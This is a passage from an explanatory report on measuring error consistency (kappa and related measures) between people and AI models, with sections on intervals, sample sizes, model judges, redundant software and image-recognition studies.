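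To compare two models with the same human, it is better to calculate the difference between their κ values on each new list and put an interval around that difference. Both models have answered the same items, so a hard list will often affect both. Athreya and Malladi point out that an interval for the difference gives a tighter comparison than two separate intervals. Separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is clear.

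### Testing whether the errors are independent

Klein and colleagues simulate pairs that make independent errors to test whether such errors could easily produce a κ as high as the observed one.

The human in the main table got 850 of 1,000 items right, but their long-run accuracy could be slightly above or below 85%. For each simulated pair, the program therefore picks a plausible accuracy for each party, most likely one close to the observed value (it draws from a beta distribution set by the numbers of right and wrong answers). It then generates 1,000 results for each party independently and calculates κ. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated κ values that were at least as far from 0 as the real one, in either direction. Geirhos and colleagues used a similar simulation in 2020 but held the accuracies fixed.

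With the accuracies in the main table, about 95% of independent pairs would have a κ between −0.06 and 0.06. A κ of 0.30 is so far outside that range that almost certainly none of 10,000 simulated pairs would reach it. The researcher should then report the p-value as below 1 in 10,000, not as 0, because a simulation can't measure probabilities smaller than one divided by the number of repetitions.

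The test can show that errors overlap more than expected by chance, but a non-significant result doesn't show that they are independent. A model with a 2% error rate makes about two errors on 100 items, which is too few to establish much. An employer should be especially wary of a sentence such as "we found no significant error consistency" in a study of a strong model, where the width of the interval is more informative.

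### How many items to use

κ is a noisy measure, and it becomes noisier as the accuracies rise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true κ of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. An observed κ of 0.5 would then be compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 0.6. Intervals are widest for a true κ near 0.5, so this is close to the worst case for a given accuracy.

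The standard large-sample formula gives the same width of 0.2 for two parties who are each right 75% of the time. At 95% accuracy the width is almost 0.4, because κ then depends on very few errors, and the researcher would need about four times as many items to bring it back to 0.2. One more shared failure raises κ by 0.21 if the two parties each get 5 of 100 items wrong, but by only 0.05 if they each get 25 wrong.

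High accuracy also biases κ downwards when there are few items. A model with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of making no errors on a set of 100 items. κ is then 0 whatever the true overlap, or undefined if the human makes no errors either. Klein and colleagues found that these zeros pull the average below the true value. The same happens in a bootstrap, where some of the resampled lists will contain none of the model's errors.

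Because of these results, they advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each party and keeping accuracy near 75% and never above 90%. Perception experiments also often aim for 75%, because participants lose motivation if they fail too often. The 75% target conflicts with the advice to keep people at 50% accuracy, which makes κ easier to interpret but the task more discouraging.

Researchers can also simulate the copying process to plan a particular study. They guess the two accuracies and κ, calculate the copied share, then generate results for the planned number of items many times to see how much κ varies. If the interval is too wide to be useful, they can add items before running the study.

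An employer whose model is right 98% of the time can't follow the advice on accuracy without testing on items unlike its real work. On 1,000 ordinary items, the model would make only about 20 errors. However, running the model on more items is usually cheap, and most of the expense is in collecting human answers. The model could answer 5,000 items that already have a reliable answer key and make about 100 errors. People would then answer those 100 items, shuffled together with a random sample of a few hundred that the model got right. Their error rate on the items the model got wrong is the conditional error rate. Weighting their error rates on the two groups by the groups' true shares, 2% and 98%, gives their overall error rate, which can then be used in the formula to calculate κ.

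The drawback is that people see an unusual number of hard items. Strigini and colleagues describe the same problem in trials of breast-screening software. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so trial organisers include many more cancers to keep the trial short, and this may change how the people reading the scans behave. Adding more of the items that the model got right reduces the problem but costs more.

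### An interval for the conditional error rate

The conditional error rate needs its own interval, with the number of errors the model made as the sample size. The main table has 1,000 items, but the 48% is based only on the 100 that the model got wrong. The 95% interval for 48 out of 100 runs from about 38% to 58%. The human clearly fails on the model's errors more often than the 15% that independence implies, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the human would solve more or less than half of them.

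With fewer errors, the choice of method starts to matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. The usual textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors, should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with 100 items it did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and both kinds did worse with fewer items. Bowyer and colleagues tested simple shares, not κ, but their results are a reason to distrust a bootstrap interval for κ from a small study too.

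They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that most statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 48 out of 100, the Wilson and textbook intervals are almost identical, but they differ more when the share is near 0 or 1. If a human solves all ten of the items a model got wrong, the textbook interval for the share the human also gets wrong runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten items are too few to rule out human errors. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

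The 2% model would make about 20 errors on 1,000 items. If the human failed on 11 of them, the Wilson interval for the human's failure rate on the model's errors would be 34% to 74%, which is too wide to be much use to an employer planning a check. With 5,000 items, the model would make about 100 errors, and if the human failed on 56 of them, the interval would be about 46% to 65%.

Asking more people to answer the same items helps less than it may seem to, because an item that misleads one person may well mislead the others. If five people each attempt the model's 100 errors, treating their 500 answers as separate pieces of evidence would make the interval too narrow. The researcher can instead calculate the share of people who failed each item and bootstrap the items, provided there are at least a few hundred of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that with fewer items, even the standard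 adjustment for grouped answers gave intervals that were too narrow. In that case, they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the grouping explicitly.

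## Choosing between error consistency and other measures of shared mistakes

A person can get the same question wrong as a model and still help catch the model's error. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B, the model chooses C, and a person who hasn't seen the model's choice picks D. Error consistency counts this as a shared failure, but an employer who rechecks questions when the two answers differ would recheck this one, and wouldn't if the person had also picked C.

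In the table used above to calculate κ, the human failed on 48 of the model's 100 errors. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 24 of those 48, a comparison of answers would miss 24 errors and expose the rest. The share of the model's errors that the human repeats exactly, or the repeat rate, is

repeat rate = conditional error rate × same-wrong-answer rate

which here is 0.48 × 0.50 = 24%. For a checker who answers every item first and then follows up every mismatch, the repeat rate equals the miss rate, provided the follow-up always finds the right answer. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so there the repeat rate is the same as the conditional error rate.

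### Failing on the same items

κ has several older relatives that also use only right/wrong records. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten statistics for groups of classifiers that vote. The simplest is double-fault, the rate of shared failures. Two others compare the four cells of the table. Write R and W for the shares of items that both get right and both get wrong, and h and m for the shares that only the human and only the model get right. Then

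phi = (R·W − h·m) / √(e_H(1 − e_H) · e_M(1 − e_M))

Yule's Q = (R·W − h·m) / (R·W + h·m)

The numerator is the same covariance as in the formula for κ, and all three measures are 0 when errors are independent. They behave differently when one party is much more accurate than the other. The next table applies them to two earlier examples. The human is wrong on 15% of items in both.

| | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 2% |
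|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Phi | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Yule's Q | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Double-fault | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Conditional error rate | 48% | 56% |

κ falls by two thirds although the human fails on a larger share of the more accurate model's errors. Q barely moves, because it compares the odds that the human fails when the model is wrong with the odds when the model is right, and neither depends on how often the model errs. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommend Q, partly because it is easy to calculate. Its weakness is that it jumps to 1 whenever one of the split cells is empty. If a model makes three errors and the human happens to fail on all three, Q is 1, and three errors are far too few to justify that.

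Anyone using a formula for κ from this literature should check it first. The pairwise formula in Kuncheva and Whitaker multiplies each party's accuracy by its own error rate, whereas error consistency multiplies it by the other party's error rate. The two formulas agree only when the accuracies are equal.

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether any of these ten statistics could predict how accurate a group's vote would be. The statistics mostly gave similar results but predicted the vote's accuracy poorly. On a set of breast cancer data, for example, the researchers built 14,700 teams of three classifiers and found only low correlations between diversity and a team's improvement over its best single member. An employer who can measure how many errors remain after a check should therefore do that and treat any diversity score as a rough guide. The scores may also not carry over between tasks.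 Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, analysed the outputs of 17 language models and found that the overlap between a given pair's errors varied substantially with the kind of task.

### Giving the same wrong answer

The largest comparison of wrong answers so far involves only models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same option when both were wrong. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from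 different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are usually more popular than others. Test writers often include one that matches a common misconception. If 60% of the people who fail a question choose one wrong option, 30% choose another and 10% choose the third, two of them choosing independently will match 46% of the time. Models also have strong preferences. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages and repeated each one 1,200 times. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still had clear preferences when Bradley removed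 the question and asked it to pick an answer from the list.

Bradley also compared 37 models on a harder test and reported how many standard deviations each pair's agreement was above random choice, with a median of 13. A higher score is stronger evidence that agreement exceeds random choice, but the score also grows with the number of shared failures, so it doesn't show how large the excess is. On ten-option questions that both models get wrong, random choice gives 11% agreement. A pair that agrees on 15% of them scores about 4 with 1,000 shared failures and about 8 with 4,000.

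Another reason to be suspicious of near-unanimous wrong answers is that the question or its answer key may be faulty. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

A better baseline accounts for the solvers' own habits. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied ordinary language models and "decision models" as graders of work against written criteria. A decision model returns only a probability for each permitted grade. The researchers took a decision model's wrong grades and counted how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to the same work. The baseline was how often that language model gave that wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and the same correct grade. A language model that marks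 everything harshly would have a high baseline, so its harshness alone wouldn't look like a shared error.

Three language models graded the work behind the 84 errors about which a decision model called Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven collections. Of their 252 grades, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error, compared with a baseline of 50%. For Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the baseline was smaller, at between 9 and 34 percentage points depending on the collection. Human graders had also disagreed among themselves about most of the work behind Jev's confident errors, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible grades.

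Exact matching can miss shared mistakes on an ordered scale, because two graders can err in the same direction without giving the same number. In the collection of essays by language learners, the language models repeated the Decider's exact errors no more often than the baseline predicted. Yet all 36 of their grades were below the human grade, as the Decider's were, and 20 were even lower than the Decider's. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

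*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposed misclassification agreement for tasks with fixed categories, such as naming the animal in a picture. It is Cohen's original kappa, calculated only on the items that both parties get wrong. Expected agreement comes from how often each party uses each category on those items. If two systems give the same wrong answer on 50 of 100 shared failures and their category preferences alone would produce 30 matches, the score is (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.29. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it alongside error consistency (κ), which is sensible because neither can replace the other. For example, two systems that share only ten failures in 1,000 items can still have a misclassification agreement of 1 if they give the same wrong answer on all ten.

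Xu and colleagues also offer a measure, class-level error similarity, for use when item-level records are missing. For each true category, it compares how the two parties distribute their wrong answers. It needs only a table of how often each category was mistaken for each of the others, so researchers can apply it to old studies. But because the measure is molar, in Green's terms, a person and a model that each mistake ten bears for dogs score as perfectly similar even if they did so on different photographs.

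### CAPA and models that judge models

CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, combines shared failures and identical answers in one score. Goel and colleagues designed it for language models, which can report a probability for every option as well as a top choice. It has the same form as κ:

observed agreement = average over items of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

expected agreement = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(k − 1)

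CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The sum over a question's options is the chance that the two models would match if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities. p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The expected agreement is calculated for two independent models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues chose an even spread because the letters A to D, unlike labels such as "cat" and "dog", mean something different in every question. Like Kim and colleagues' baseline, the even spread makes agreement look more surprising than it is when one wrong option is especially tempting.

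Cohen's kappa can be high when applied directly to the chosen letters, even if two solvers' errors are independent. Two such solvers who are each right 90% of the time choose the same letter on about 81% of four-option questions. If the four letters are equally common, the chance agreement in Cohen's formula is 25%, so kappa is 0.75. Nearly all of the agreement comes from questions that both solvers answer correctly.

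When probabilities are unavailable, as they usually are for people, CAPA can treat each chosen answer as having a probability of 1. For questions with two options, it then equals κ. The next table shows this calculation for the human and model with 48 shared failures, assuming every question has four options.

| Same wrong answer on | κ | CAPA | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 48 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0% |
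| 16 of 48 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 24 of 48 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24% |
| 48 of 48 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 48% |

CAPA rises as more errors match, while κ stays the same. In the first row, comparing answers would expose every error, but CAPA is still 0.12 because the pair are both right on more items than independent solvers would be. An employer who wants to know how many errors this comparison would miss should use the repeat rate.

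Probabilities help most when a model is undecided. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although the models are almost identical. Under CAPA, this counts as half agreement. An undecided model also does not fully agree with an exact copy of itself, so a low CAPA can reflect uncertainty as well as differences between the models. For a group of people, a researcher could use the share who chose each option as the group's probabilities, which gives the chance that a randomly chosen person would match the model.

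Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models that grade other models favour those similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. The marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Accuracy explained part of this, because accurate models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and was still statistically significant for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

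Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism. They used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Models got credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and lost marks for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Both teams also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which makes it harder to find a strong judge that makes different mistakes. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer ones Rao and Callison-Burch tested in 2026 also repeated one another's errors.

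### Choosing the wrong answers that many people choose

Exam data rarely allow a researcher to calculate κ, but if they include how many students picked each option, they can show whether a model's wrong answers are the popular ones. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, defined an alignment score for this, based on distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question:

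alignment score = share of students who chose the model's wrong option / share who chose the most popular wrong option

In their example, 30% of students chose B, 20% chose C and 15% chose D, all wrong answers. A model that chose B would score 1, and one that chose C would score 20/30, or 0.67. The researcher averages the scores over all the questions the model gets wrong.

The score is not corrected for chance, so it is easy to overrate. A model that picked among those three wrong options at random would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.72. An average of 0.75 over many such questions would therefore be only slightly better than random. A researcher should calculate the score expected from random choice on the actual questions and report it next to the model's.

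The score also ignores how many students got the question wrong. If the shares had been 3%, 2% and 1.5%, choosing C would still score 0.67, although 93.5% of students would have answered correctly. A high score may help a teacher who wants a model to suggest tempting wrong options, but it doesn't mean a person checking the model would be likely to make the same error.

For each question, Liu and colleagues also correlated the probabilities a model gave to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. With only three wrong options and no ties, Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, can take just four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so only an average over many questions is informative. Liu and colleagues had 3,202 questions.

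### Finding the same items hard

A researcher with results from many people and many models can check whether the same items are hard for both groups. The usual method is to calculate the share of people and the share of models that fail each item, rank the items by each share, and take Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Several runs of one model can replace the group of models, but a single run can't, because it gives only a pass or fail for each item.

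If different people answered different items, raw failure rates can mislead, since an item may look easy only because strong students happened to get it. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, separates the two by giving each person an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one point higher has a 73% chance. The model assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Fitting it to people and AI models together would therefore assume that the order is the same for both groups, which is what the researcher wants to test. It is better to fit the Rasch model to each group separately and compare the two sets of difficulties.

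Group results are of very little use for predicting whether one person checking a model's answers will share its mistakes. Suppose people and models both fail half the items 10% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with independent failures on each item. Both groups rank the items the same way, so the correlation is 1. Yet κ between one person and one model is only 0.02, and the person fails on about 17% of the model's errors, barely more than the 15% expected by chance. The correlation also ignores how often each group fails overall. It would still be 1 if people failed three items at rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and models failed them at 30%, 60% and 90%.

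Small groups add noise. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of seven independent classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. Even if all items are equally hard, the share of the seven that are right will vary by luck from item to item. This variation lowers the correlation between two groups, so a weak correlation based on seven people may only mean that the group was too small.

### How shared difficulty produces shared errors

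Mixing easy and hard items raises κ, sometimes substantially. If a person and a model each fail 5% of 800 easy items and 50% of 200 hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group, they will both fail about 2 easy items and 50 hard ones, or 52 in total. Each fails 14% of the items overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, they would share about 20 failures. In this example, κ is 0.27, and the person fails 37% of the items the model fails.

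Software engineers worked out the general rule in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and then taking a majority vote of the outputs. This only works well if the programs fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs that programmers might write which would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random,

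share of inputs on which both fail = e² + variance of difficulty

where e is the average error rate. In the example above, this is 0.0196 + 0.0324 = 0.052. The errors are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Low error rates don't make errors independent. If programs almost never fail except on a few awkward inputs, their errors will overlap heavily.

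Voting can help much less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee imagined programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, with all the failures on about 1% of inputs. If the errors were independent, a vote among five such programs would cut failures by a factor of more than 100,000. Because the failures are concentrated, the factor is about 100. On any input that more than half of the programs get wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result more likely.

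*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that programs' errors are independent, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on one million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the errors were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

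Some of the shared faults were mistakes anyone might make. Several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle between them could be 0 degrees as well as 180, or the reverse. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. On those failures alone, the pair's agreement depends heavily on the measure, with κ about 0.28, phi 0.40 and Q 1. If each program had been used to check the other, the second would have caught 84% of the first one's errors, but the first would have caught none of the second's.

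Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Another explanation they offer is that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

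Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same population, but Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods, so an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. Joint failures are then less likely, and can in theory be rarer than if the programs failed independently. Suppose a person fails 5% of one half of the items and 25% of the other half, and a model does the reverse. Each is wrong on 15% overall, but the person fails on only about 8% of the items the model gets wrong, and κ is −0.08. An employer may therefore gain more from a checker whose strengths differ from the model's than from a slightly more accurate one with the same weaknesses as the model.

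To find out how much of κ comes from shared difficulty, a researcher can group the items into bands by how often other people fail them, then calculate κ within each band. In the example with 200 hard items, κ would fall to 0. If κ stayed well above 0 in narrow bands, the person and the model would share something more specific, such as a misconception. The failure rates must exclude the person being compared, whose own errors would otherwise affect the bands.

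Knowing the cause also helps an employer choose a remedy. In the same example, one person fails on 37% of the model's errors. A second person with the same error rates would fail on about half of those, because most are hard items, so 18% of the model's errors would get past both people. If all the errors were independent, 2% would get past both. Giving the first person more time or better tools for the hard items might help more than adding a second person.

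### Which measure to use

| Decision | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on a checker who answers first and follows up mismatches | Repeat rate, or the conditional error rate if only right/wrong records exist | The conditional error rate is too pessimistic when wrong answers differ |
| Which of several models makes the most human-like errors | κ, with both accuracies and the human-human ceiling | Unequal accuracies lower κ |
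| Which model should judge another | Repeat rate against a baseline, or CAPA if probabilities are available | Wrong options are not equally tempting |
| Whether a model falls for students' misconceptions | Distractor alignment score | Random choices can also score highly |
| Which topics are hard for both people and models | Correlation of item difficulty | It does not describe any one checker |
| Whether to rely on a checker who reads the model's answer first | Miss rate from an experiment | Separate answers cannot replace the experiment |

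## What image-recognition studies found

The longest record of error consistency between people and machines comes from object recognition. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 17 image classifiers. Sixteen were convolutional networks, then the standard design, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The other was CORnet-S. Its designers built it to imitate the primate visual system and called it the best current model of the part that recognises objects.

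People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks worked with ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities within each broad category (all the dog breeds for "dog") and chose the category with the highest average. Only two people classified the ordinary photographs, while ten classified the line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. For cue-conflict images, the shape counted as the right answer.

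| Pair, on cue-conflict images | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a widely used network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Designing CORnet-S to imitate the brain did not make its errors more like people's. The highest error consistency (κ) between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest between two people, and CORnet-S misclassified largely the same images as ResNet-50.

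Networks that did better on ImageNet did not have higher κ with people on cue-conflict images or line drawings. They had higher κ on silhouettes and lower κ on ordinary photographs, although the photograph result comes from only two people, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

### How unequal accuracy lowers the scores

Unequal accuracies cap κ, so Klein and colleagues object that many human-model scores would be low even without any difference in strategy. The cue-conflict images are an extreme case. People named the shape on 78% of them on average, and ResNet-50 on 18%. With those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half the maximum.

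The overlap in failures is larger than a κ of 0.068 suggests. Given the average accuracies, that κ means people failed on roughly 25% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong and 10% of those it got right.

On these images, however, the accuracy gap is itself evidence of a different strategy. When ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape only 21% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version trained only on pictures with the textures of paintings. It chose the shape 81% of the time, and its κ with people was 0.195. κ added little because the accuracies already showed most of this difference.

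The cap may also explain why silhouettes were an exception. People got about 75% of them right, and the 16 networks got between 24% and 56%. The highest possible κ therefore rises from about 0.19 for the least accurate network to 0.60 for the most accurate.

The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. Each was right on 18% of the cue-conflict images, so their κ could have reached 1. The finding that these two networks resembled each other more than two people did is therefore safer than the finding that they barely resembled people.

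### More data, captions and image generators

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and pictures that were blurred, rotated or had noise added. Between four and ten people answered each set, again seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets.

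Two years later, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested programs that generate images from text on the same pictures. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had a generator such as Imagen or Stable Diffusion reconstruct it once for each label, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original picture as the generator's answer. The table shows a selection of models from both studies.

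| Model | Training | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million pictures, with machine-made labels | 83% | 0.17 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion pictures | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 400 million pictures with text from the web | 71% | 0.28 |
| Parti | Generating pictures from text | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating pictures from text | 69% | 0.26 |
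| Imagen | Generating pictures from text | 71% | 0.31 |

Imagen set a new record for agreement with people, but two people agreed with each other considerably more. Relying on shape wasn't enough to close this gap. On cue-conflict images, Parti chose the shape over the texture 92% of the time, compared with a human average of 96%, yet its overall κ was only slightly above ResNet-50's.

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models in 2021, but its κ was about the same as AlexNet's. Unequal accuracy may be part of the reason. On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were more accurate than the models, and κ rose almost in step with the models' accuracy. On the other 12, the models were more accurate than people, and κ did not rise with the models' accuracy. The cap on κ would push the scores in this direction, because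 a better model is closer to human accuracy on the first five sets and further from it on the other 12.

Training data affected which images the models got wrong more than their design did. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs. Its κ was only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on pictures with painted textures. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67), and unequal accuracy may account for some of it on the other sets. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in those pictures but not in general. A model that learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them would fail on a cow on a beach, and so would another model trained on the same photographs.

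No single factor tested explained CLIP's high κ. Noisy Student had one of the lower scores despite learning from nearly as many images, so the number of training images alone didn't explain it. Training a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP made little difference. CLIP's training method also worked badly when a ResNet-50 replaced its usual architecture, which suggests that the method and architecture matter in combination.

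### Which differences survive resampling

The 2021 study published its κ values without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues obtained the original answers and recalculated the whole benchmark 10,000 times using the bootstrap. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with them.

Many of the differences between models were unreliable, and every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The broad order was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, which means about 94% of pairs kept their order. The benchmark can therefore distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom, but not models in adjacent ranks.

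These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Klein and colleagues resampled the participants' answers, but some sets had only four participants, and a different four might have given different scores. Resampling also doesn't correct for unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues considered leaving out the conditions where accuracy was most unequal, but these differ from model to model, so the models would no longer have been compared on the same pictures.

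The Brain-Score benchmark uses the 2021 human data and divides each κ by the κ between people. Klein and colleagues used the copying model to simulate the missing answers of the benchmark's models. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second, so the ranking gives little reason to prefer the model in second place to the one in eighth.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

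Researchers still use the 17 sets of pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, uses them to test models trained both to generate images and to classify them. But blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so models trained on web pictures have probably seen some like those in the sets.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as covering a picture with patches of other pictures. They gave 19 people 2.5 seconds to look at each distorted picture. The average person got 47% right and the best person 55%, compared with 68% for the best of 58 models. κ between models and people varied widely but reached only about 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

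That conclusion is hard to support from these data. Only one person saw each picture, so there is no human-human κ to compare with. On the 2020 cue-conflict images, human-human κ was only 0.33. If people agree as little on the new distortions, a κ of 0.4 would already be as high as the κ between two people.

Current chatbots that accept pictures are vision-language models, which usually pass the picture through a vision encoder (a component that turns it into numbers) and then to a language model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) compared each of 11 such models with its own encoder on cue-conflict images and found κ between 0.51 and 0.79. Eight of the 11 used the same CLIP encoder, so products with different names can share errors because they contain the same encoder.

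*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) also found a gap between models and people in chart reading. It correlated the errors of models and people on six tests but did not calculate κ. For every model, the correlation with people was far lower than the correlation between two halves of the human group.

The most human-like results so far come from silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi found that 34 of their 45 models were more accurate than the ten people, and that four of these matched or exceeded the average κ between two people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the human average. Several of them were as accurate as the top four, so accuracy can't explain all of the differences in κ.

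It probably explains some of them. If people got about 75% of these silhouettes right, as they did in 2020, the highest possible κ is 0.5 for a model that is right 90% of the time and only 0.27 for one that is right 95% of the time. The test also had only 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the highest of 45 scores is probably partly due to luck. Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human-human figure.

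Which models make the most human-like errors depends on how long people view the picture. In their picture-question study, Kang and colleagues tested six models of an older type, including CLIP, that process the picture before they receive the question. These models' errors were most like those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, although the overlap was about what accuracy alone would predict. Newer models process the picture and the question together. On average, their errors were most like those of people who looked for as long as they wanted, and this overlap was greater than accuracy alone would predict.

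### What applies to a human check

The method and the warning against using one model to check another without measuring their shared errors both apply to any task in which people and models answer the same items. If two models were each right 90% of the time and had a κ of 0.71, like CORnet-S and ResNet-50, the second would get 74% of the items the first got wrong wrong too. An equally accurate person with a κ of 0.28, CLIP's average with people, would miss 35% of them. These percentages assume that the κ values would be the same on easier material, which nobody has shown.

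The evidence is less clear on how closely today's strongest models resemble one another. Among 518 questions that people had answered correctly with unlimited time, Kang and colleagues found only two that nine or more of the 11 strongest vision-language models they tested got wrong. This suggests that strong models rarely all fail together on questions that people can answer, so a second model might catch some of the first one's errors.

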